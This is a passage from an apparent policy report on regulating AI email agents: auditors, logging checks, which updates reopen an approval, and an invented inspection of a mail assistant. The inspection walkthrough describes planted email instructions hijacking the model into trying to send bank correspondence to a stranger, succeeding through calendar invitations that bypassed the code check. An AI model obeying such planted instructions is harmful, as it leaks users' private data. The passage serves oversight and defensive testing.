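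An assessor inside the company can examine unreleased models and internal records that an outside laboratory would never receive. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's invitation, whereas these assessors depend on the companies for access. They also mostly study the behaviour and risks of models, so a regulator can learn little from their presence at a model developer about a mail assistant that another company builds on the developer's model.

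The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA encourages companies that train and evaluate advanced agents to use independent auditors, but it is voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, including METR, instead of established security firms. Such firms would know more about networks and access rights than METR, which knows more about models. An agent platform needs both kinds of examination, and a regulator could require them without prescribing who does them.

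### Checks after the sale

An approval describes the product on the day of the test, so the regulator also needs to see what happens to customers afterward. Logs can show this if they record the right events. In June 2023, a Microsoft log that recorded which messages an account had opened let the US State Department discover that intruders were reading its email. Only customers on a more expensive plan received that log at the time, but Microsoft later gave it to more customers at no extra charge.

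An inspector can also test an agent's log. The inspector plants a harmless instruction in an email to a test mailbox and asks the assistant to read it. A week later, the inspector asks the maker to produce the text of the instruction from its records. If the maker can show only that the assistant opened an email, the log would be of little use after a real attack. This check costs almost nothing and doesn't require reading customers' private messages.

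In market surveillance, authorities obtain products already on sale and test them. In September 2023 the French radio agency ANFR ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 because the agency's tests found that the phone exceeded a European limit on the energy the body absorbs. Apple issued a software update to fix this. Such an order can therefore lead to a quick repair even from a very large company, but this one came after the phone had been on sale for almost three years.

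For agents, authorities could act sooner by concentrating on products that have many users or have just gained a powerful tool. They should open ordinary accounts without identifying themselves, because a maker can switch features on and off for individual customers. The European Union requires makers to report exploited vulnerabilities, and these reports can also help authorities choose what to test, although a maker with poor logs will detect few exploits to report.

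### Which updates should reopen an approval

Makers may change an agent's model, instructions or tools every week. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impossible, and a rule that required it could make products less safe. Under the US validation scheme for encryption software, for example, a certificate covers particular versions, so a maker that fixes a flaw may need a new validation, and the wait has often exceeded a year. Government agencies could then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected but uncertified one.

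A better rule would reopen only the evidence that a change affects.

| Change | Evidence it affects | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| A repair to unrelated code | Usually none | Run its automated tests and release the repair |
| A new model, or a new rule for which model handles a request | Estimates of resistance | Repeat adaptive attacks before general release |
| New standing instructions | Estimates of resistance | Repeat a smaller set of attacks, and more if the results change |
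| A new tool, connection or outward route | The named worst case and the tests of every control | Reopen the approval before release |
| A looser default or a weaker rule | The claim that the control exists | Reopen the approval before release |
| An attack on a similar product | Whatever claim the attack contradicts | Check its own product at once, and switch the feature off if necessary |

After a maker replaces a model, earlier tests of the code controls remain valid only if those controls don't rely on the model. If a model decides which messages are sensitive, replacing it also means retesting that control. Makers that keep their main limits in ordinary code could therefore update their models faster, which gives them a commercial reason to prefer such limits.

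Some changes happen without the maker releasing anything. A tool supplier can rewrite the tool description that the model reads, or change what the tool does by updating the supplier's own servers. The maker should keep a digital fingerprint of each description, treat a tool as new if its description changes, and require suppliers by contract to announce changes in what a tool does. What an agent stores in memory can also change its behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

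A regulator could approve frequent updates in advance, as American rules for medical devices allow. A maker can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change within it. A plan for the mail assistant could allow weekly model updates as long as the code controls stayed the same and the success rate of adaptive attacks stayed within a stated limit.

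A maker might split one large change into many small ones that each seem harmless. The regulator should therefore compare each release with the version it last approved, not with the release just before it. It should also require a full reassessment at fixed intervals, because attacks improve even when the product doesn't change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that industry groups told NIST that rarely updated frameworks would have difficulty keeping pace with agents.

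### Inspecting one duty

An invented example shows how a regulator could check the duty to include a deterministic layer, which is ordinary code that prevents each worst case the maker has named. The mail assistant's maker has named a stranger stealing correspondence as a worst case. It claims that in version 4.2 no information from the mailbox can reach a new address unless the user has approved that exact message.

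1. **Routes.** The inspector compares the maker's list of outward routes with the component list and the code. The maker has listed sending, replying and forwarding. The inspector finds two more, because the assistant can also load images from the web and invite people to calendar events.
2. **Existence.** On a fresh installation, approval for new addresses is on. The code sends every email through the same check, and it blocks all outside images. The inspector finds no such check for calendar invitations.
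3. **Direct test.** The inspector bypasses the model and gives the code the tool calls that a hijacked model might output. The code blocks 60 emails to new addresses, including some with disguised spellings. It also refuses when the inspector changes a message after approval or tries to use one approval twice. But it sends a calendar invitation to a new address with a paragraph about the bank account in the description.
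4. **Attack on the whole product.** Specialists send planted instructions to an ordinary account and revise them after each failure. In 300 attempts, the model tries to send the bank correspondence to a stranger 12 times. The code stops the ten attempts that use email, and the two that use calendar invitations succeed.
5. **Records.** The maker's log contains both invitations and a pointer to the email that prompted them, so an investigator could reconstruct the theft.

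The maker's claim covered every message, so the counterexample from the direct test is enough to show that the maker broke its promise. A reply that only two of 300 attacks (0.7%) succeeded would not change this. The good log meets a separate duty but doesn't excuse the failure.

Version 4.2 fails the inspection. The maker can either put calendar invitations through the same approval check or stop the assistant from inviting new addresses. The maker then has to repeat the direct test on all five routes, since the repair may have changed code they share. The specialists don't need to repeat all 300 attacks if the model is the same, but they should spend some time attacking the new check. If version 4.3 passes, the approval covers these five routes, and the maker has to reopen it before adding a sixth.
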